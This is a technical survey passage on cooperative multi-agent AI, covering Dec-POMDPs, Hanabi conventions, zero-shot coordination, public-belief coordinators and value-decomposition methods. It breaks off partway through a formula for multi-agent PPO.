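# Cooperative multi-agent search and learning: what advance agreement makes possible, and how agents coordinate without it

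## Cooperative games, hidden information and levels of advance agreement

Cooperative multi-agent search and learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies teams of agents with a shared goal. Each agent sees only part of the situation and must act on what it sees. Learning improves the agents' behaviour over many practice games before deployment. Search compares actions by simulation at the moment of decision, as a chess program does. Both work well when the agents have settled beforehand how each will behave, but can fail badly otherwise. For example, two robots on a collision course pass safely if both swerve right or both swerve left. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that robots from separate training runs pick a side at random, and so crash half the time.

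### The formal model

The standard description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Some authors prefer the plainer name "common-payoff game". In the notation of Treutlein and colleagues, lightly simplified, it has these parts:

- agents numbered 1 to $N$;
- a set $S$ of states, each a complete description of the situation, and a distribution $b_0$ from which the first state comes;
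- for each agent $i$ a set $A_i$ of actions, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state;
- for each agent a set $O_i$ of observations, with probabilities that depend on the state and the last joint action;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a single number that the whole team receives;
- a horizon $T$, the last time step.

An agent never sees the state itself. It has its action-observation history $\tau_{i,t}$, the list of everything it has done and observed up to step $t$, and its policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action for every history it might have. One policy for each agent makes a joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$. The team's aim is to make the expected return as large as possible:

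$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Many papers also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so later rewards count less. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy is extremely hard in the worst case, even for two agents.

A lone agent can work out from its own history how promising its position is, but Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) note in *Off-Belief Learning* that for a member of a team, the value of a history is undefined until someone specifies which policies led up to it. A teammate's move is evidence about what the teammate saw only if the observer knows when the teammate would have made that move.

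### Hanabi

Most of the experiments use Hanabi, a card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed as a benchmark. Players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards, or four in games with four or five players. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

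On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens. The player names a colour or a rank to one teammate and points out every matching card in that teammate's hand. Discarding a card, face up, recovers a token. A player can play a card without knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour, it joins the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. The score is one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules a team that loses its third life scores zero, though many researchers count the cards played up to that point.

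In Dec-POMDP terms, the state contains every hand and the order of the deck, and each player's observation leaves out that player's own cards. The players share the score and have no separate communication channel. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, and naming the colour and rank of 25 cards, one card at a time, would take 50. Even when hints cover several cards at once, their literal content cannot fully identify every card the team needs to play.

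### Grounded information and conventions

Suppose a player learns from a partner's hint that one of her cards is green. Hu and colleagues use this example to distinguish two kinds of information. The card's colour is grounded information, because it follows from the rules regardless of who gave the hint or why. If the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, she can also infer that she should play it, but this inference depends on their convention.

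The chance that the hinted card is playable depends on the convention her partner follows. Suppose the green stack stands at 2, so that only a green 3 can be played, and she sees no green cards besides the two in the stack. Eight green cards remain (two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5), so the hint alone gives her a one-in-four chance of holding a 3. Under the agreed convention, she is certain of it. If her partner follows the convention loosely, and would point out an unplayable green card a third as often as a playable one, her chance is one half. If her partner learned the opposite convention, naming the colour of cards to keep, her chance is zero, and the team loses a life if she plays the card.

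The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, write the update for agent $i$, after partner $j$ takes action $a^j$ and agent $i$ observes $o^i$, in a form equivalent to this:

$$B^i(\tau_t) \;\propto\; B^i(\tau_{t-1}) \;\pi^j(a^j_t \mid \tau_{t-1}) \;P(o^i_t \mid \tau_{t-1}, a^j_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a possible course of the whole game, including hidden cards, and $B^i$ is the probability that agent $i$ assigns to it. The last factor comes from the rules, and the middle factor is the partner's policy. An agent that knows this policy can learn from the partner's choice of hint as well as from the hint's content. If the agent doesn't know the policy, it can leave the factor out and use only grounded information, or it can guess the policy.

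Human Hanabi players get a great deal from hints beyond their literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) examined 9,017 plays from two-player games on hanab.live, a public Hanabi website, and calculated each play's exact chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. The gap doesn't measure convention alone, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces one without any agreement. The site's community also publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players may well show a smaller gap.

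Some of the taught readings are far from the hint's literal meaning. In a finesse, Player 0 points out Player 2's red 2 before the red 1 has been played. Player 2 will assume the card is playable. Player 1, who plays before Player 2, can see that mistake coming and has to work out why Player 0 would give such a hint. The sensible explanation is that Player 1 holds the red 1, probably as the newest card, and should play it now. One hint token then gets two cards played. Hints in two-player games can also point to a card they do not touch. Plays of such cards are rare, but *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found that those following a colour hint exceeded the literal prediction by 61 points in the hanab.live games.

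### Common knowledge and Lewis's account of convention

A finesse works only if each player can rely on what the others know and on what they know about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge using the example of a class whose instructor is running late. If every student has privately heard about the delay, it is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In symbols, let $K^1(A)$ stand for "every agent knows $A$" and $K^m(A)$ for "every agent knows $K^{m-1}(A)$"; then $A$ is common knowledge if $K^m(A)$ holds for every $m$. A hint in Hanabi is public, so its content is common knowledge at the table. A player's hand is not,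 although in a three-player game it is common knowledge between the other two. The agents' policies can also be common knowledge, but this requires an agreement because the rules of a game don't reveal them.

The philosopher David Lewis made common knowledge part of his definition of convention in 1969. He started from coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in several mutually beneficial ways. For example, two friends want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they meet at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis counts a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation as a convention if five conditions hold and are commonly known. Everyone conforms to it. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. They have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone prefers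 that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. Finally, everyone would have the same preference for some other, incompatible regularity if people were following that one instead. This last condition makes conventions arbitrary, so "green means keep it" would have worked as well as "green means play it" if both players had adopted it. The definition does not require anyone to have explicitly agreed to the convention. Critics have attacked nearly every part of it. Tyler Burge objects that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative, like an isolated community that believes its language is the only possible one.

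### Self-play and cross-play

Burge's case resembles that of a trained neural network. Bard and colleagues call the conventions of a learned policy a convenient abstraction, because their learning agents never represent conventions explicitly. The agents develop matching habits by practising together, and a designer who looks only at the team's score may not notice that the habits are arbitrary.

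Researchers bring this out by testing in two ways. Self-play means training or testing a team whose members one learning process optimised together, and its score is simply $J(\pi)$. Cross-play means testing a team assembled from agents that came out of separate processes. For two players, let $\pi$ and $\rho$ be joint policies from two such processes, each with a part for player 1 and a part for player 2. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as the average over the two ways of mixing them:

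$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[J(\pi_1, \rho_2) + J(\rho_1, \pi_2)\Big]$$

The average accounts for differences between the two seats. One player may move first or see things the other cannot, so a newcomer might do well in one seat and badly in the other. With more players, the average covers all the ways of assigning the separately produced policies to the seats.

Suppose the swerving robots receive a reward of 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash. A team $\pi$ that always swerves left scores 1 in self-play, and so does a team $\rho$ that always swerves right. Their cross-play score is 0, which cannot be predicted from their self-play scores alone.

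The most common form of the test is inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same algorithm. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number used to start the computer's random choices. The scores form a square table with one row and one column for each run. The diagonal holds the scores of each run paired with itself, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. A cross-play score far below the diagonal scores means that the agents depend on habits they formed with their training partners.

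### Who agrees on what

An advance agreement gives an agent information about its partner's policy, which is the middle factor in the belief update. Agreements differ in how much of that policy they specify and in who can make them.

The fullest agreement covers a complete policy and the search procedure that will improve on it during play. Normally, only a single designer who controls every agent can arrange this. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) call this case decentralised control in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*. The agents still act on separate information, but the designer can give them anything else in common. In the strictest version that Lerer and colleagues describe, the agents share a starting policy, a search method and even the random seed. The search estimates the value of each action from random simulations, so agents need the same seed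 to rerun a teammate's search exactly and find out what the teammate would have done with each hand it might hold.

Players who have never trained together can also agree on conventions stated in words. Hanabi players who have never met agree to follow the published H-Group conventions, and people at a casual soccer game agree on who plays in goal. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and applies the idea to artificial agents. The agents may come from several designers, or some of the players may be people, and each party has to turn the same text into behaviour on its own. The text will not cover everything; according to one guide for Hanabi players, no guide could deal with every situation.

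Several designers may instead agree only on a learning rule, a general procedure that takes a game as input and returns a policy. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of car makers whose autonomous vehicles will meet in traffic situations that nobody specified in advance. Each designer runs the rule separately, obtains a whole team and keeps one member. The members they keep then play together for the first time. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of choosing a rule that makes these members play well together. A rule that returned the same policy on every run would be as good as agreeing on the policy itself, but ordinary self-play, run twice on the swerving problem, may return two teams whose members collide when the teams are mixed. Treutlein and colleagues would let the designers share high-level ideas for the algorithm but not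 code, parameters or random seeds, since designers could use those to agree on an arbitrary choice.

Finally, there may be no advance agreement at all. In ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls one agent and sends it to join people or teammates built by unknown designers. In zero-shot coordination, designers share a learning rule and also know that their agents' partners were built to play with strangers. An ad hoc teammate may not have been, and may follow conventions that only its old team understood. The newcomer can rely on the rules of the game and the grounded information they guarantee. It has to infer anything else from how its teammates play or from any earlier experience with other partners.

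## How an agreed coordinator turns a team into one decision-maker

A designer who controls every agent can set the joint policy before play, but still has to find a good one. The standard methods for a single agent cannot be applied directly. A game with two cards shows why. Player 1 draws card 1 or card 2 with equal probability and hides it from player 2. Player 1 then publicly plays A or B, neither of which has any direct effect. Player 2 names a card, and the team scores 1 if player 2 is right and 0 otherwise.

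### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming solves a decision problem backwards. It finds the best action for every situation at the last step, records what each situation is worth, and uses those values to choose actions one step earlier. When an agent cannot see the state, the situations are its possible beliefs, where a belief gives a probability to each possible state. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, say the method works because, given the belief and a plan for the future, the expected reward does not depend on the policy the agent followed to get there. The planner can therefore find the best action for each belief separately.

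A team member's own belief lacks this property. Suppose player 2 has just seen A and considers naming card 1. That answer is worth 1 if player 1's policy is to play A only with card 1, 0 if it is to play A only with card 2, and 0.5 if it is to play A always. Similarly, when player 1 holds card 1, the value of playing A depends on how player 2 will interpret it. The backward calculation therefore cannot start, because valuing the last move requires knowing the policy for the first move, which in turn depends on the policy for the last.

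One approach is to hold player 2's policy fixed while improving player 1's, then swap, and repeat until neither player can improve the result alone. This process always stops, but it may stop at a bad joint policy. If player 1 always plays A and player 2 always names card 1, the team scores 0.5 on average. Neither player can raise that score alone, because player 2 would ignore any signal from player 1, and player 2 can learn nothing from an action that never varies. Mahajan and Mannan warn that a joint policy that no single agent can improve may be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

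### How hard the problem is in general

Bernstein and colleagues studied the yes-or-no question of whether, for a given Dec-POMDP and horizon, some joint policy has an expected total reward at least as high as a given target. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in that class.

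For a single agent that sees the state, the same question can be answered in polynomial time. For a single agent with partial observations, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With a second agent, a polynomial-time method is provably impossible, and any exact method probably needs doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

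The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which specifies a set of tile types, which pairs may sit side by side or one above the other, and the size of a square grid. A few digits are enough to specify a huge grid. In the corresponding game, each of two agents privately learns one randomly chosen position and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one legal tiling, for example because the positions are neighbours and the tiles clash. Neither agent knows the other's position, so the team can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both agents agreed in advance on one legal tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether the team can always avoid a penalty therefore means deciding whether a legal tiling exists.

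The number of policies also shows the difficulty. An agent that acts five times, seeing one of two observations before each action and choosing between two actions, can face 62 different observation histories. A policy fixes an action for each history, so the agent has $2^{62}$ policies, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. A team of two such agents has the square of that number of joint policies.

Sokota and colleagues point out that getting within a fixed margin of the best return is also NEXP-complete, so settling for a nearly optimal policy does not help in general. These worst-case results rule out a method that is both efficient and reliable on every game. But the hardest games may be few, or unlike the ones people care about, as Sokota (2020) suggests in the master's thesis on which the group based its paper of the same title.

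### The coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, found a way to use dynamic programming for teams that share some of their information. They split each agent's information into a public part, which every agent has, and a private part. They imagined a coordinator who sees only the public part and directs the whole team.

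Mahajan and Mannan explain that a plan every agent can follow has to start from information every agent has, but choosing actions from that information alone would waste what the agents know privately. The coordinator therefore issues prescriptions rather than actions. A prescription tells an agent which action to take for each piece of private information it might have. In the card game, a prescription for player 1 might be "with card 1 play A, with card 2 play B". Player 1 looks at the card and plays the matching action, which the coordinator does not know in advance.

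Each step of play goes as follows:

1. The coordinator holds a public belief $b_t$, which gives a probability to each possible hidden situation $x$. A situation includes the state and every agent's private information.
2. From this belief the coordinator chooses a set of prescriptions $\Gamma_t$, one for each agent.
3. Each agent looks up its own private information in its prescription and takes the action it finds there.
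4. A new public observation $z$ arrives, which may include the actions, and the coordinator updates the public belief.

The update is Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(x') = \frac{\sum_x b_t(x)\,P(x', z \mid x, \Gamma_t)}{\sum_{x,\,x''} b_t(x)\,P(x'', z \mid x, \Gamma_t)}$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the team could have reached situation $x'$ and produced the observation $z$. The denominator makes the updated probabilities sum to 1. The formula includes the prescriptions because the same public action means different things under different prescriptions.

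The team now amounts to one decision-maker with partial observations, whose "actions" are sets of prescriptions. Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, uses the same construction for selfish players, and proves for games with fixed private information and public actions that the next public belief depends only on the current one, the prescriptions and the observed actions. How the coordinator came to choose those prescriptions makes no difference. This is the property that an individual team member's belief lacked, and with it the backward calculation works again:

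$$V_t(b) = \max_{\Gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_t + V_{t+1}(b') \,\big|\, b, \Gamma\big]$$

$V_t(b)$ is the best expected reward still available from public belief $b$, and $b'$ is the belief after the next observation.

During play, each agent carries an identical copy of the coordinator, as Sokota and colleagues describe it, so no separate coordinator has to exist. All the copies receive the same public observations, so they compute the same belief and produce the same prescriptions. Each agent follows the prescription addressed to it. The agents send no messages beyond what the game already makes public.

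Nayyar and colleagues proved that every joint policy has a corresponding coordinator's strategy with the same expected return, and vice versa. If the cards and all other chance events are the same in both versions, the agents take the same actions at every step. The best strategy for the coordinator is therefore the best joint policy for the team. The result requires the public record to keep everything that enters it, because the belief update would no longer work if the agents could forget public information.

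### The card game worked through

Player 1 has two possible cards and two possible actions, so there are four prescriptions. Player 2 has no private information, and a prescription for player 2 is simply a card to name. At the last step the coordinator names the more probable card, so a public belief is worth the larger of its two probabilities. Working backwards gives a value for each of player 1's prescriptions:

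| Prescription for player 1 | Public belief after A | Public belief after B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1: play A. Card 2: play B | Certainly card 1 | Certainly card 2 | 1 |
| Card 1: play B. Card 2: play A | Certainly card 2 | Certainly card 1 | 1 |
| Play A with either card | 0.5 for each card | Cannot occur | 0.5 |
| Play B with either card | Cannot occur | 0.5 for each card | 0.5 |

The coordinator compares whole codes, each paired with its best reading, so it does not get stuck at 0.5 as the players did when they improved one at a time.

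But two prescriptions tie for best. Suppose player 1's copy of the coordinator picks the code in the first row and player 2's copy picks the one in the second. Player 1 draws card 1 and plays A. Player 2 applies Bayes' rule correctly, becomes certain of card 2, and names it. Player 2 also names the wrong card when player 1 draws card 2, so the team's value falls from 1 to 0. Player 2 would have done better by ignoring the action and guessing. If each copy broke the tie with its own coin toss, the codes would match half the time, and the team would average 0.5, no better than if player 1 had sent no signal.

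### Where the prior agreement enters

The imagined coordinator is legitimate because someone chooses all the agents' policies before play starts, or, as Mahajan and Mannan put it, "planning is centralized". The agents do not need to agree on anything during the game, but their copies of the coordinator must start with the same model of the game, including the probabilities of chance events, and the same rule for turning a public belief into prescriptions. That rule must settle ties, and if it uses random numbers, every copy must use the same ones.

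When agents update their beliefs, they use the prescriptions in place of the partner's policy. Nayyar and colleagues stress that agents still cannot predict one another's actions exactly, because they do not see one another's private information. But they know exactly how each teammate will map that information to an action, and this keeps their public beliefs consistent.

Garrido-Merchán's monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the related point that a common-payoff game can be treated as a single decision problem over joint actions if a central planner chooses them, but not if the agents learn independently. The conversion preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will choose. In the card game, for example, the best achievable value is 1 even when the players score 0.

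### The price in prescriptions

Public information can reduce the planner's work. Nayyar and colleagues give an example in which two agents each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each agent has 16 policies, so checking every pair takes 256 evaluations. A coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, each agent has four prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs to check, or 32 evaluations in all.

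How much this helps depends on how much information the agents share. If they share everything, a prescription is just an action and the team is an ordinary single agent. The coordinator gets no feedback if they share nothing, so it in effect has to choose the entire joint policy in advance.

An agent with $k$ actions and $m$ possible pieces of private information has $k^m$ prescriptions. The card game has $2^2 = 4$. In two-player Hanabi, a player's private information is the partner's hand, which at the start of the game can be any of more than six million hands, counting the order of the cards. The number of prescriptions for a single move therefore has millions of digits. The complexity result of Bernstein and colleagues still applies when a team uses a coordinator, but the difficulty moves from the number of joint policies to the number of choices at each step and the size of the public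 belief.

Garrido-Merchán classes the coordinator as an exact reduction, a conversion that provably preserves the value of every solution, and notes that such conversions have drawbacks. He puts in the same class a related method that Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues developed separately from Nayyar's group, in which the coordinator sees only which time step it is. According to Sokota and colleagues, Dibangoye's solver handled games with hundreds of states.

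Garrido-Merchán warns that Dibangoye's conversion, though exact, poses a problem for learning because updating its beliefs requires the game's transition and observation probabilities. An agent that knows the game only from playing it does not have them. The coordinator's Bayes update uses the same probabilities, so it has the same limitation unless the designer supplies the rules of the game or the agent learns a model of them.

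### Small games as a test

Sokota and colleagues used Tiny Hanabi, a suite of six games created by Neil Burch and Nolan Bard, to test whether the coordinator's guarantee matters in practice. Each player receives a private card. Player 1 acts, player 2 sees the action and responds, and the game ends. The games have at most three cards and three actions per player, so a computer can find the best joint policy by checking them all.

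They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation and improves it with practice. Q-learning solved all six games when the situations were public beliefs and the actions were prescriptions. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats its teammate as part of the environment, solved three. Three more elaborate methods (hysteretic Q-learning, value decomposition networks and the Simplified Action Decoder) solved four each, and an actor-critic method solved one. The researchers tuned every method over nine settings and averaged the results over 32 runs, so poor settings probably don't explain the gap. In separate experiments for the master's thesis, Sokota tried ten variants of independent learning, and none solved game C at any setting.

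Another game, E, shows what the coordinator gains. Player 1 has a safe action, B, after which the right reply earns 8 whatever the cards. Player 1 can instead use a code, playing C with one card and A with the other, so that player 2 knows both cards and can earn 10 every time. But if player 1 plays A or C regardless of the card, player 2 can't tell which card player 1 holds, and the best reply earns only 5 on average. Two agents that learn separately can easily conclude that B is best, because A and C earn more than B only after both agents have adopted the code. The coordinator directly compares the 10 from using the code with the 8 from playing B.

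These games are very favourable to the coordinator because player 1 never has more than nine prescriptions, the number in game E. The results show that the method finds codes missed by separate learners, but not whether it works in larger games.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Jakob Foerster and colleagues addressed that problem in 2019 with the Bayesian Action Decoder, which applied the coordinator approach to two-player Hanabi. The exact public belief was too large to feed to a neural network, and there were too many prescriptions to list, so they approximated both.

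To represent the belief, they treated the parts of the private information as independent, then applied a procedure to correct some of the resulting error. This saves a great deal of space but loses connections between cards. For example, if a hint implies that exactly one of two cards is playable, separate probabilities can record that each card has an even chance of being playable, but not that exactly one of them is.

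For the prescriptions, the network chooses an action for each possible piece of private information separately. In symbols, with $\Gamma^i(s_i)$ for the action that agent $i$'s prescription assigns to private information $s_i$:

$$P(\Gamma \mid b) = \prod_{i}\prod_{s_i} \pi\big(\Gamma^i(s_i) \mid b\big)$$

In the card game, this means one probability of playing A with card 1 and another with card 2. Such a policy can commit to either code, but it cannot choose between the two codes with equal probability while avoiding the useless prescriptions. That would require setting both probabilities to one half, which makes all four prescriptions equally likely.

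The decoder, trained with a method that develops a population of agents side by side, reached the best results of its time on two-player Hanabi. Yet Sokota and colleagues report that it cannot solve Tiny Hanabi's game E. A policy of this form can get stuck there when player 1 plays A with the first card and the safe B with the second, which earns the team an average of 9. Changing the action for either card alone never improves this average, and reaching 10 requires changing both at once.

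### Cooperative approximate policy iteration

Sokota and colleagues made the opposite trade with cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), which keeps an exact public belief in compressed form, consisting of the public history and each agent's contribution to the probability of reaching each situation. Like the decoder, CAPI chooses an action separately for each piece of private information, but only to propose candidate sets of prescriptions. At each decision it generates 10,000 sets and scores each by adding the expected immediate reward to a neural network's estimate of the next public belief's value. It then picks the best set and trains the policy to propose similar sets more often. Because CAPI compares complete sets of prescriptions, it can find a code that no series of single improvements would reach.

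One of the two test games, Trade Comm, is similar to the card game but larger. Two players each privately receive one of 12 items. They take turns announcing one of 12 words, then each privately requests one of the 144 possible trades. They score 1 if both requests match the items they hold, and 0 otherwise. Twelve words are just enough to give each item its own word. A player can do this in 479,001,600 ways, all equally good if the partner uses the same assignment. Player 1 has about 8.9 trillion prescriptions for the first announcement, but CAPI's proposal policy covers them with only 144 probabilities.

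CAPI found an optimal joint policy in 30 of 32 runs, each of 2,000 practice games. None of the five comparison methods from the Tiny Hanabi test found one in any run, even with 24 hours of training and as many as 100 million practice games. The game counts are not directly comparable, because CAPI follows every possible branch of each game while the other methods play out one.

The other test was Abstracted Tiny Bridge, a two-player bidding game with more than 50,000 states. The largest game in many earlier papers on Dec-POMDPs had 256. Each bid both signals the player's hand and limits the contracts still available. CAPI solved the game in 18 of 32 runs, and the other methods never solved it.

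Scaling to this size meant losing the guarantee of an optimal solution that an exact coordinator provides, and CAPI missed the optimum in 14 of the bridge runs. CAPI also can't handle games as large as the decoder can, such as two-player Hanabi, because its public belief, even in compressed form, generally grows exponentially with the length of the game.

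## Learning a joint policy before the agents are separated

The coordinator needs the rules of the game and a public belief small enough to compute. In large games, designers usually let the agents practise together in simulation instead, and adjust their policies until the team scores well. During play, each agent then acts using only its own action-observation history. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution when training also uses information that no single agent will have during play, such as the full state. The policies adapt to one another during practice, and this serves as an unspoken agreement.

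### Independent learners and the climbing game

The simplest approach gives each agent its own learning algorithm and treats teammates as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied it in repeated games where each agent makes one move. An agent keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the reward for each of its own actions. After playing $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it moves the estimate a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $r$:

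$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,\big(r - Q(a)\big)$$

A lone agent's estimates converge to the true average rewards if it keeps trying every action and lowers $\lambda$ slowly. With a teammate, an action's average reward depends on what the teammate does, so it changes as the teammate learns. An action that earns a high reward only in combination with a particular reply also looks bad while the teammate is exploring, because the teammate is then choosing replies at random.

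Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has both problems. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown:

| | A plays $a_0$ | A plays $a_1$ | A plays $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays $b_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays $b_1$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, A's actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and B's earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore come to prefer their last action, and the team starts out earning 5. While A keeps playing $a_2$, B discovers that $b_1$ earns 6, and once B has switched, A discovers that $a_1$ earns 7. The agents then stay at 7 and miss the 11. For $a_0$ to become A's best choice, B would have to play $b_0$ rather than $b_1$ about 77% of the time, but the team earns −30 whenever one agent alone tries $a_0$ or $b_0$.

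Claus and Boutilier showed that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium if they gradually reduce their exploration. An equilibrium is a joint action that neither agent can improve alone, but another equilibrium may be better.

They also tested agents that observe each other's actions and learn a separate value for every joint action. These agents did little better, because each chose its action by averaging the joint values over its prediction of the partner's behaviour, which gave nearly the same values an independent learner would have. Changing how the agents chose their actions helped more. In a related game with two outcomes worth 10, a safe one worth 2 and penalties for some mismatches, the agents valued each action by what it would earn if the partner matched it, weighted by how likely a match seemed. They reached 10 every time. Without the weighting they did badly, because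 neither agent considered which 10 the other was aiming for.

### Improving one policy at a time

Alternating maximisation, the procedure from the card game, removes the moving target by holding one policy fixed while the other improves. In the climbing game, if A starts with $a_2$, B's best reply is $b_1$, A's best reply to that is $a_1$, and the process stops at a payoff of 7. It also stops at 7 if A starts with $a_1$, and reaches 11 only if A starts with $a_0$. Each start would lead to the same pair of actions even if the 11 were raised to 1,000.

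Tian, Gong and Jiang, in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020), compare the trap to a shared language, in which one speaker gains nothing by switching alone, even if the listener knows the other language better. Their method changes one decision together with decisions that follow from it, down to a fixed depth, and keeps the best combination if it raises the team's value. A formula splits the total change in value among the altered decisions, so the method doesn't have to re-evaluate the whole game for each candidate. The method provably never makes the policy worse in small games. A version for large games, applied to bidding in bridge, beat the championship-winning program WBridge5 by 0.63 international match points per deal, compared with a previous best margin of 0.41.

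Neural networks usually learn by gradient steps, small changes to all their parameters in the direction that raises the reward. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, proved that when agents share a reward and each follows the gradient for its own parameters, they take exactly the same steps as a central learner that adjusts all the separate policies at once. Peshkin and colleagues also proved that every strict equilibrium, where any change by one agent alone lowers the reward, is a local optimum for this kind of learning. Agents that adjust their policies simultaneously can therefore still get stuck at an equilibrium such as the 7 in the climbing game.

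Separate policies also cannot produce coordinated random choices. In Peshkin and colleagues' example, one controller picks the drink and another picks the food, and the ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. If each controller randomises separately at those rates, 18% of the meals are mismatched.

### Dividing the team's value among the agents

Centralised training can learn a value for the whole team and still leave each agent able to act alone. Value decomposition networks (VDN) do this by writing the team's value as a sum. In the notation of Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, with $\mathbf{h}$ for all the agents' histories and $\mathbf{a}$ for their joint action:

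$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + \dots + Q_M(h_M, a_M)$$

In training, the algorithm compares the sum with the team's results and corrects all the terms together. In play, agent $m$ needs only its own term $Q_m$, and takes the action that makes it largest. This works if the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action, which researchers call the individual-global-max condition:

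$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_M} Q_M(h_M, a_M)\Big)$$

A sum always meets the condition, but it can describe only games in which the benefit of one agent's action does not depend on what the others do. If VDN learns the climbing game from data in which all nine joint actions appear equally often, the least-squares sum gives −9.2 to the joint action worth 11 and 8.8 to the one worth 5, so the agents choose the joint action worth 5.

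QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing function that a network learns:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = f\big(Q_1, \dots, Q_M;\, s\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_m} \ge 0$$

The function can use the full state $s$ because the agents do not need the function during play. The inequality means that raising one agent's term never lowers the team's value, which preserves the individual-global-max condition. Unlike a sum, QMIX can exactly represent a game in which a box moves only if both agents push. Neither method can represent a game in which an agent's better action depends on the partner's simultaneous choice, such as the two robots choosing a side. The agents may still do well in such a game, since only the top-ranked joint action has to be right, but there is no guarantee that they will.

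Bhustali and colleagues found this difficulty in a practical problem, maintenance planning with one agent for each of four components. When the system needs all four components, a repair is useful whatever the other agents do, and the learned policies cost 0.3% more on average than a near-optimal central plan. When any one working component is enough, one agent's repair can make another's wasteful, and the policies cost 10.3% more on average. These averages cover several kinds of learning method, so value decomposition does not explain the whole loss, but the paper's analysis of a one-step version of the problem shows that value decomposition can lead to the wrong choice.

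### Centralised critics and shared parameters

Actor-critic methods train two things: an actor, which is the agent's policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. Only the actor is necessary during play, so the critic can use information that the agents will not have. The best-known method of this kind is multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). *TANDEM* (2026) describes its critic as a function $V(s)$ of the full state. Each policy then learns by maximising:

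$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_m\,\mathcal{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_m, 1-c, 1+c)\,\mathcal{A}\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_m = \frac{\pi_m(a_m \mid h_m)}{\pi_m^{\text{old}}(a_m \mid h_m)}$$

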